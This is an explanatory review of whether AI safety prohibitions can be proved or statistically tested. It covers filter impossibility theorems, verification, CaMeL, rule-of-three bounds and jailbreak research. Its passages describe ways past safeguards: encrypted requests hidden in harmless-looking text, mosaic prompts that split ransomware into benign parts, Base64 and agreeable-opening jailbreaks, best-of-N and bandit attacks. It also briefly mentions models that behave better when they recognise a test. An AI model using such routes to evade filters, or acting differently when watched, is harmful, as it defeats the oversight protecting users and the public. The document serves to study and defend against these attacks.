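*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that no filter can always tell whether a program read or written by a language model would do something forbidden, such as deleting a user's files. A filter that could do this for every program could also determine whether any given program ever stops. It would check a new program that runs the original to the end and then deletes the files, which happens only if the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether programs stop, so the filter's problem is undecidable. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

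Glukhov and colleagues then prove a result about ordinary text. Suppose a filter permits a bread recipe and forbids a recipe for nerve gas. Some cipher turns the nerve gas recipe into the bread recipe. If the user might hold the key, the bread recipe could be the nerve gas recipe in disguise, and a consistent filter must forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every text, so the filter has to forbid everything or permit everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any cipher the user describes, and that the filter checks only the output and has no way to determine which ciphers the user knows. Models made too many mistakes in 2023 to satisfy the first assumption unaided, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with access to a program interpreter could.

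This proves less than it seems to. A code designed to turn a particular nerve gas recipe into a particular bread recipe has to contain most of the nerve gas recipe, so anyone who can write the code doesn't need the model. General-purpose encryption works on any message, but its output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can block.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* how an attacker can hide an encrypted request in ordinary text, so that the prompt no longer looks like gibberish. A program that writes text uses random numbers to choose each word. Good encryption produces numbers that look random, so the attacker can use the encrypted request in place of the random numbers. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless text from that program, but a recipient who has the program can work backwards from the words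 to the numbers and recover the encrypted request.

The attacker still needs encryption that the main model can undo and the filter cannot. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that takes a set amount of computation to solve. The puzzle is to calculate

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, cryptographers believe, has to square a number $t$ times in succession, and extra processors don't help. The attacker chooses the primes and can set the puzzle quickly. The main model has time for all $t$ squarings, whereas a filter that must run much faster does not. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is therefore some model and some source of harmful prompts such that no fast filter can distinguish the two kinds. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker,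 even a filter slower than the model fails.

The theorem's weak point is that it proves its result only for "some model". Ball and colleagues construct a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. They admit that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, for example, a thief exploited an apparently theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to take more than $60 million. That is a fair reason for caution, but the theorem rules out only a filter that works for every conceivable model without examining the model's internals. It leaves open whether a good filter exists for any model that a company has actually trained.

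The paper also contains a theorem about filtering outputs, but it applies only when the harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. The paper acknowledges that an output filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily tell whether an output is harmful. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen are easier to recognise than such a business plan, although experts will disagree about borderline cases. The paper's general conclusion that filters outside the model cannot provide safety is therefore too broad for some of the most important red lines.

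Glukhov and colleagues describe a simpler attack that may matter more in practice. With "mosaic prompts", a user obtains a forbidden result by requesting permitted parts in separate conversations. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that find files, encrypt them and display a message, and each has legitimate uses. The user has to know how the parts fit together, though the model might explain that too. Even a filter that judges every conversation correctly can fail to prevent the result if it judges each one separately. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

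### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Real computers are finite, so undecidability does not strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues concede. In principle, a tester could try every prompt up to a model's maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query a model may have to try every input, so proof is practical only for sets of inputs with a structure that mathematics can exploit.

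A more serious objection is that an input can exist without anyone being able to find it. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key is secure because nobody can search all $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys, even though one of them opens it. A language model could be secure in the same way. Wolf and colleagues weaken this hope, because their proof gives a method for constructing the prompt, and the method worked on a real model. But they had the model's weights, so they could fine-tune a badly behaved copy to write the prompts. Someone with access only to a chat window would need a substitute for that copy, and only attack experiments can show how hard it is to find one.

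Developers need to show that a model obeys prohibitions while remaining useful, since a model that refuses every request will never help anyone build a weapon but has no other use either. The trade-off between compliance and usefulness can be measured. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average score for good behaviour that a developer can reach for a given amount of change to the original model. Generating several answers and keeping the best one comes close to that limit. However, a prohibition has to withstand the worst prompt an attacker can find, and an average over ordinary prompts is little evidence of how the model will respond to that prompt.

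### A certificate against added words

Some defences come with a proof. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called erase-and-check, designed to stop an early type of jailbreak that adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. The procedure deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. It runs a safety classifier on the original prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the classifier flags any of them.

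The proof is short. If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the classifier flags the original request, the procedure rejects the longer prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

The whole procedure is therefore at least as accurate against this attack as the classifier is on plain harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier fine-tuned for the task, caught all 120 harmful requests in the test. Llama 2, used as a classifier without special training, caught 92% of 520. Without the procedure, an automated attack needed only 12 added tokens to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero. With either classifier, the procedure still labelled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly.

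| Where the attacker may add tokens | What the procedure must check | Cost with DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | One version for each number of erased tokens | Up to 20 times faster than with Llama 2 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to $d$ tokens | About 0.3 seconds per prompt for 30 tokens |
| Scattered anywhere | Every subset of up to $d$ tokens | About 28 seconds per prompt for 6 tokens |

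The number of checks rises steeply as the attacker is given more freedom. A 30-token prompt has about 768,000 subsets of up to six tokens. More checks also create more chances of a false alarm, and Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when attackers could insert a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt.

The certificate covers only additions to a request that the classifier already recognises. It does not cover requests that an attacker has rephrased, translated or wrapped in a long story. The accuracy figures of 92% and 100% were measured on a list of requests, not proved, and the proof extends that accuracy to a larger set of inputs.

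### How large a network anyone can verify

Formal verification attempts something more ambitious, a proof about the network's own calculations. The verifier receives a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a property $\psi$, and tries to establish that

$$\forall x \in X: \psi(f(x))$$

Most current verifiers calculate bounds. Given a range for each input, they use simple arithmetic to find a range for each number in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. These ranges can become much wider than the true ones. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer calculate $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is $2x_1$, which also lies between −2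 and 2. A verifier that doesn't track how $y_1$ and $y_2$ are related can only place the sum between −4 and 4. Over many layers such errors multiply until the bounds are too loose to prove anything.

Better methods track the relations between numbers and, where the bounds remain too loose, divide the problem into cases. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron can create two cases. A network with 300 of them can have up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Verifiers can usually rule out most of these in groups, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

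The largest network in the field's annual verification competition in 2026 had 138 million weights, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It classifies photographs, and entrants must check whether small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture can alter its answer. The 2023 version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the US Senate had more than 1,000 times as many weights.

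For transformers, the type of network behind language models, the gap is far wider. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, and the models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For each image, the verifier must show that the classification stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1/255.

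One of the competition's tasks comes close to a behavioural prohibition. It uses two tiny classifiers of about 4,000 weights each, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and the other for medical queries. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then generate rewordings of the sentence, draw a box around the resulting points and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. Ladner and colleagues include the proposers' suggestion that such a classifier could screen inputs to a larger system. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or any rewording that lands outside the box.

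Memory is another practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two techniques to spread the work over two processors. One halved peak memory but gave looser bounds for deeper networks. The other cut peak memory by 34% to 39% in wide networks without changing the bounds. These savings are useful but small compared with a thousandfold difference in size.

Stating a prohibition formally may be harder than scaling verification to large models. Most of the competition's properties compare numbers, for example requiring that the score for "stop sign" stay above every other score. No such comparison expresses "this answer would help someone make a biological weapon", so even a developer with unlimited computing power would have no property for the verifier to check.

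### Guaranteed Safe AI

Russell and 16 co-authors proposed a research programme in 2024 that confronts this problem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
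- A verifier, which produces a proof or a reliable probability bound that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

One of their examples is translating software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model describes the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A language model such as GPT-4 or Claude writes the translation, and the verifier checks it. Nobody needs to understand the language model, because the system can discard any translation that isn't proved to meet the specification. The proposal Russell co-authored thus allows an opaque language model inside a system with a guarantee, provided that something else checks the model's output.

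The programme rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at Level 1, and one form of automated red-teaming is at Level 4. Strong guarantees begin at Level 8, where the developer can calculate how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked.

The specification is the hardest component for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice proves harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A simpler measure could replace "harm" in the rule, but a system optimised to satisfy that measure may do so in ways that are still harmful.

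The paper also answers the objection that the world is too complicated to model, arguing that a guarantee can include uncertainty about the model of the world. If that model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is correct but not very comforting, because an error rate of one in 1,000 per step reduces the guarantee to 37% over 1,000 steps.

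They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, an adequate world model must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a safety proof must cover every harmful plan the system could carry out. They argue more convincingly, in their third reply, that all safety methods rest on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Others can then check them, as demonstrable compliance requires.

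Ball and colleagues raise a different objection, to a related plan by Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the programme, and others. The plan is to build a trustworthy AI that explains the world without pursuing goals and could vet the actions of a more dangerous one. Ball and colleagues argue that a guard weaker than the system it supervises will miss some harmful requests. An equally capable guard might avoid this, but then there would be little reason to use the untrusted system at all. The objection has force against a guard that must recognise harm unaided, but less against a verifier that requires a proof with every output, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Such a verifier would block any output that lacks a proof, which could severely limit the system's usefulness.

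AI may make proofs easier to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues expected it to take over much of the specialised labour of verification, and there is now some evidence for this. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, did most of the work, over two months, on the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition. Easier proofs would allow developers to verify more software, but wouldn't solve the problem of how to define harmful advice.

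### Enforcing a rule outside the model

A developer can avoid part of the difficulty by limiting what the model can do. The clearest example is CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent will read.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a later analysis, explains that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box. The system expresses its plan for a task in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter carries out the plan, labels each piece of data with its origin, and checks every use of a tool against a policy before allowing it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to a colleague, but an attacker has planted a different address in the minutes. A policy could forbid sending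 files to any address that came from an untrusted document. The interpreter would then block the message even if the model had accepted the planted address.

Unlike training a model to ignore suspicious instructions, this approach puts the rule in ordinary software, which engineers can inspect and perhaps verify. The rule's strength does not depend on how persuasive the attacker is. It is also more precise than a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. A sandbox that allows email allows all email, including a plausible message that sends private data to a thief.

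*Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that even restricted Python has features that make a program's behaviour hard to predict before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end. CaMeL is also limited by its purpose, which is to protect users from third parties. A prohibition on weapons advice has to hold when the user is the attacker and the answer itself is forbidden.

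### Which prohibitions can become formal rules

Proof is realistic when a prohibition concerns an action that the model can take only through software the developer controls. A ban on breaking into computer systems can become a rule that an agent may connect only to machines on an approved list, using credentials that their owners issued. A small program can enforce this rule, and engineers can verify that program without understanding the model. A ban on self-replication can likewise become a rule that nothing the model controls may read the file containing the model's weights or start new computers. Access permissions can enforce a rule about webcams.

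The formal rule is always narrower than the prohibition, so an agent might obey the rule and still break the prohibition, for example by using an approved machine to attack another or by persuading a person to copy its weights. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as its designers intended, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Still, an inspector can examine these specific assumptions one by one, much as a nuclear regulator checks whether two pumps share a power supply.

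Prohibitions on defamation, discrimination and weapons advice concern what a text means and what a reader could do with it. No gate can check for these with a simple test, so a classifier has to estimate whether a text breaks the prohibition. Sometimes a developer or regulator can apply a formal rule at a later stage instead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, since a machine can compare a genetic sequence with a list. This could prevent some attacks even if a chatbot gave the advice, but the chatbot would still have broken its prohibition.

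Compliance with some rules can be proved only in part. A company can prove that a model never receives a customer's medical records, but not that the model will never repeat a private fact from its training data. The company can also guarantee that the screen always shows a notice that the user is talking to an AI, but not that the model will never claim to be human.

An open-weight release has no gate that the developer controls. Developers currently have no proof for such models, or for weapons advice from any language model, and have to rely on tests.

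## What a clean test record shows statistically

If a developer sends a chatbot 10,000 requests for weapons advice and it refuses them all, arithmetic gives an upper limit on how often the chatbot breaks the prohibition. The limit holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use, and attackers look for conditions that the tests left out.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance of a violation in one test, and suppose that every test has the same chance and that the tests are independent. The probability that all $n$ tests are clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a statistician asks which $p$ would produce such a record only one time in 20:

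$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests without a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications. The rule also explains why drug trials of a few thousand patients can miss rare side effects.

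| Clean tests | Violation rate still plausible | Violations a day in a billion similar messages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Up to 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | Up to 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | Up to 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | Up to 1 |

The last column assumes that all the messages resemble the tests, which is unrealistic if the tests were all requests for weapons advice. If one message in 100,000 is such a request, a billion messages a day contain 10,000 of them, and the limit after 10,000 clean tests is three violations a day. The true rate may also be far below the limit, or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations, as in the table. It recommends starting from what is already known about the rate.

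Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, took that approach to safety-critical computers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches a system run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The observer's probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

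$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

If we count tests instead of hours, 10,000 clean tests give a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will be clean, and a chance of about one in 100,000 that the next billion will be. An observer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons, not the tests. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system's median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test begins. Such a belief is hard to justify for a language model because its workings are opaque.

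The graders matter as well. If they notice only half of all violations, 10,000 apparently clean tests leave room for 6 violations in 10,000.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots existed. Their most commonly quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

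Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that cause failures more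 and more rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers who patch jailbreaks as people report them should expect a similar slowdown, at least for failures that users come across by accident.

Backup programs can fail together just as backup pumps can. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. This supports the earlier doubt about multiplying a model's miss rate by its classifier's.

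Language models have an advantage over flight computers in that a test can take seconds and a developer can run thousands at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could in theory verify extreme reliability if a system receives few inputs in use and can be run much faster than real time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought computers had become cheap enough to make very extensive simulated testing feasible. They expected other doubts to matter more as a result, such as whether the test equipment and the judging of results could be trusted. A company that already answers a billion messages a day could conceivably run three billion tests, but it would find it much harder to show that those tests resemble what people will send next year. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that reliability measured in one environment does not carry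 over to another, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on software.

Regulators still allowed software in aircraft. The aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures, and instead prescribed good development practice and documentation. British nuclear guidance said that analysts should never assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

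Aviation, one of Russell's models, has accepted critical software without the numerical proof that he says other industries provide. This weakens his precedent but offers little reassurance, because Littlewood and Strigini considered the aviation guidelines inadequate. They did not conclude that testing is useless, and in 2011 they called the idea of one numerical ceiling for all software absurd, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Supporting the nuclear figure of one failure in 10,000 demands, for instance, takes only 30,000 representative trials without a failure.

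### When someone is trying to cause a failure

The rule of three assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests and that the outcome of one trial does not affect the next. Attackers break both assumptions because they choose inputs they expect to work, try again after a refusal, and tell other people what succeeded.

Repetition alone makes a large difference. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

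$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 30,000 attempts, the chance is 95%. A developer with 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would give an attacker a 95% chance after only 10,000 attempts.

Once attackers share a wording that works, the average violation rate matters much less than the highest violation probability $p(x)$ that any of them has found. A random sample of prompts will probably not include the input $x$ with that probability.

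The calculation can also overstate the danger. If a model's output has no randomness, sending the same request 10,000 times produces the same refusal 10,000 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that figures for repeated attacks are meaningful only if the attempts differ, either because the attacker varies the prompt or because the model or its defences behave randomly. It recommends that researchers report how many distinct responses they received for each request.

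*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) measured what repetition achieves in practice. The attack makes random changes to the surface of a prohibited request, submits the variants one after another and stops at the first success. Let $A(N)$ be the share of requests in a test set for which at least one of $N$ variants worked. Across many models, and for more than one type of input, the results roughly followed a power law:

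$$-\log A(N) = aN^{-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fitted for each model. If 100 attempts succeed on 10% of the requests and $b$ is 0.5, the formula predicts that 10,000 attempts will succeed on 79%. Hughes and colleagues used the curve to forecast the results of larger runs from a tenth as many samples. The 2024 fit was imperfect, and for GPT-4o the attack's success rate appeared to rise somewhat faster than the formula predicted.

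*Escaping Alignment* (2026) casts more doubt on the formula, finding that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. Another group had reported that the curve becomes exponential when $N$ is large, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the test sets. Each request has its own chance of success per attempt, so the easy ones succeed early and the average curve flattens as the hard ones remain. But any finite list has a hardest request, and once $N$ is large enough to give even that one a good chance of success, the remaining failures disappear quickly. A longer list might contain harder requests and keep the curve flat for longer. This gives developers reason to be wary of extending such a curve far beyond the number of attempts that anyone has made.

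Attackers can also learn from each attempt. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested bandit algorithms, which try several options and increasingly favour those that work, on known jailbreaks. Using only the 10 least effective of 70 jailbreaks, three of these algorithms reached an average attack success rate of about 50% across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for choosing among the same 10 at random. A test that draws known jailbreaks at random can therefore seriously understate how often a fairly unskilled attacker would succeed with the same collection.

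Statistics can still help if testers count attackers instead of prompts, since that unit matches the threat. Suppose a developer could recruit 300 teams at random from everyone with a specified level of skill, give each a month, and find that none succeeds. The developer could then use the rule of three to estimate that fewer than 1% of such teams can succeed in a month, whatever methods they use. With only ten teams, the upper limit would be 26%. In practice, there is no list of potential bioterrorists to sample from, and next year's teams may have better tools or may copy one another.

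### Forecasts from near misses

A clean record usually leaves out how likely each prompt was to produce a violation. Two prompts may both have produced refusals, although one had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a violation and the other a one-in-50 chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that have not yet happened. The paper calls the chance that a given prompt produces the forbidden behaviour its elicitation probability, written $p(x)$ in the opening section. A developer can estimate it by generating many answers to the same prompt, or calculate the probability of one particular forbidden answer directly from the model's word probabilities.

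The researchers estimate how the highest elicitation probability in a sample of prompts rises as the sample grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability reached or exceeded by only one prompt in $n$. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for a broad class of distributions the score of $Q(n)$ rises linearly with $\log n$ when $n$ is large. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger $n$.

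For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen by one third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in $n$, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. All 1,000 tests would probably have come out clean, but the probabilities measured in them would point to a much higher risk from the worst prompt in a larger set.

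Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 prompts and used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the danger from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. Of the forecasts, 72% came within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

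Most of these tests measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated hundreds of answers per prompt where necessary and searched them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere, its average error was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

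Developers can use these forecasts as a warning that a clean test set is misleading, but the forecasts are not accurate enough to certify a low rate. With an error factor of 50, a forecast of one violation a year could mean about one a week. The longest forecast in the study covered 500,000 prompts. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion messages would mean extending the line across six powers of ten. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales but have not checked.

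New types of attack are a more basic problem, because the method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study attackers who adapt. If all the test prompts are direct questions, the ten most dangerous provide no evidence about a jailbreak that works through a long conversation or an unfamiliar code. Testing more direct questions would make the forecast more precise but would not fill this gap. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic, so that a developer can intervene when the highest elicitation probabilities rise. That could catch an attack that develops gradually, but not one that works the first time someone uses it.

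### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Another approach uses the model's internal calculations. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion using only about 65,000 runs of a model. With that many runs, simple sampling would usually give an estimate of zero. To obtain the true values for comparison, they ran each model on more than four billion random inputs, which was practical because the models were tiny, with one to four layers.

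Their more successful approach was importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for the bias. If $P(x)$ is the probability of an input in normal use and $R(x)$ is its probability in the biased sample, each failure counts as $P(x)/R(x)$ of a failure. For example, a failing input that is 1,000 times more common in the biased sample counts as a thousandth of a failure. Red-teaming can then be used to estimate how often the model fails in normal use, provided that the tester knows both probabilities and can find at least one input that causes the failure.

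Wu and Hilton's other approach tries to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. It records the numbers inside the model shortly before it chooses a word, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts from different runs. This turns $n$ real records into $n^2$ artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. Importance sampling gave better estimates in the experiments, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it would fail. If a model calculates a cryptographic code from its input, nobody can find an input that yields a particular code, although the probability of that code is easy to work out.

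Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest outputs because the search finds nothing, which an auditor might mistake for safety. The recombination method tends to overestimate the probability because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not. Parulekar and Liu propose approaching the rare event in stages, so that five stages with a one-in-ten chance each give an estimate of one in 100,000. Their method was more accurate than recombination in two of three small models and nearly tied with it in the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, however, recombination could score better because it errs on the high side, which may be the better kind of error for a weapons prohibition.

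Both studies estimate the chance that a model outputs a single chosen word, given inputs from an artificial distribution such as random English words or fragments of computer code. Advice about a pathogen would be many words long, and nobody can specify the distribution of messages that future attackers will send. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. That would include the unknown jailbreak, but perhaps with a probability of one in $10^{50}$, far below anything these methods have measured. The developer would also need to decide what estimate is low enough when an attacker can deliberately choose the input that works.

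### Why an update restarts the count

All of these methods depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does, its test record is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The methods also depend on the model staying the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair to a program may introduce a new fault, possibly one much worse than the old. The only way they see to gain high confidence in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

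Retraining a language model can change its answers to requests unrelated to the reason for the update. If a developer wants to show by testing alone that violations stay below one in a million, each new version needs its own three million clean trials. Rerunning the old test set takes less work, but it proves little if the developer trained the new version on the prompts that defeated the previous version. The model may have learned to refuse those prompts without learning to refuse others like them.

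A developer could argue that its methods have worked on every earlier version. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much this is worth to an observer who starts with no opinion of the methods. After $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successful releases in a row, the eleventh has a 92% chance of meeting the standard, but only if the developer knows that the first ten met it and the eleventh is not a very different kind of model.

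## Experiments with automated jailbreak attacks

Forecasts based on past tests can't account for attacks that nobody has tried, so researchers write programs to search for new ones. Wolf and colleagues' theorem left open what an attacker with only a chat window could use in place of a badly behaved copy of the target. The results of these searches show that another company's language model often works.

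### Why safety training fails on unusual inputs

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the attacker might add an innocent-looking instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase. Training has taught the model to follow such instructions, and a refusal is unlikely to follow an agreeable opening. When the researchers replaced that opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, which suggests that the attack depended on the agreeable opening.

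The second cause is mismatched generalisation, which arises because a model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. For example, a model may learn from web pages to read an encoding such as Base64, which represents data as plain characters, while its safety training consists mostly of requests in ordinary sentences. It can then understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. Attackers can exploit the same gap with ciphers, translations and unusual formats.

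Wei and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, with no more access than a chat user has. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. Those 32 requests had informed the models' safety training.

The two causes explain why these attacks worked, but they are still only a hypothesis about jailbreaks in general. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this hypothesis prominent, but adds that researchers do not sufficiently understand why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second cause by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that its safety training did not cover the combination.

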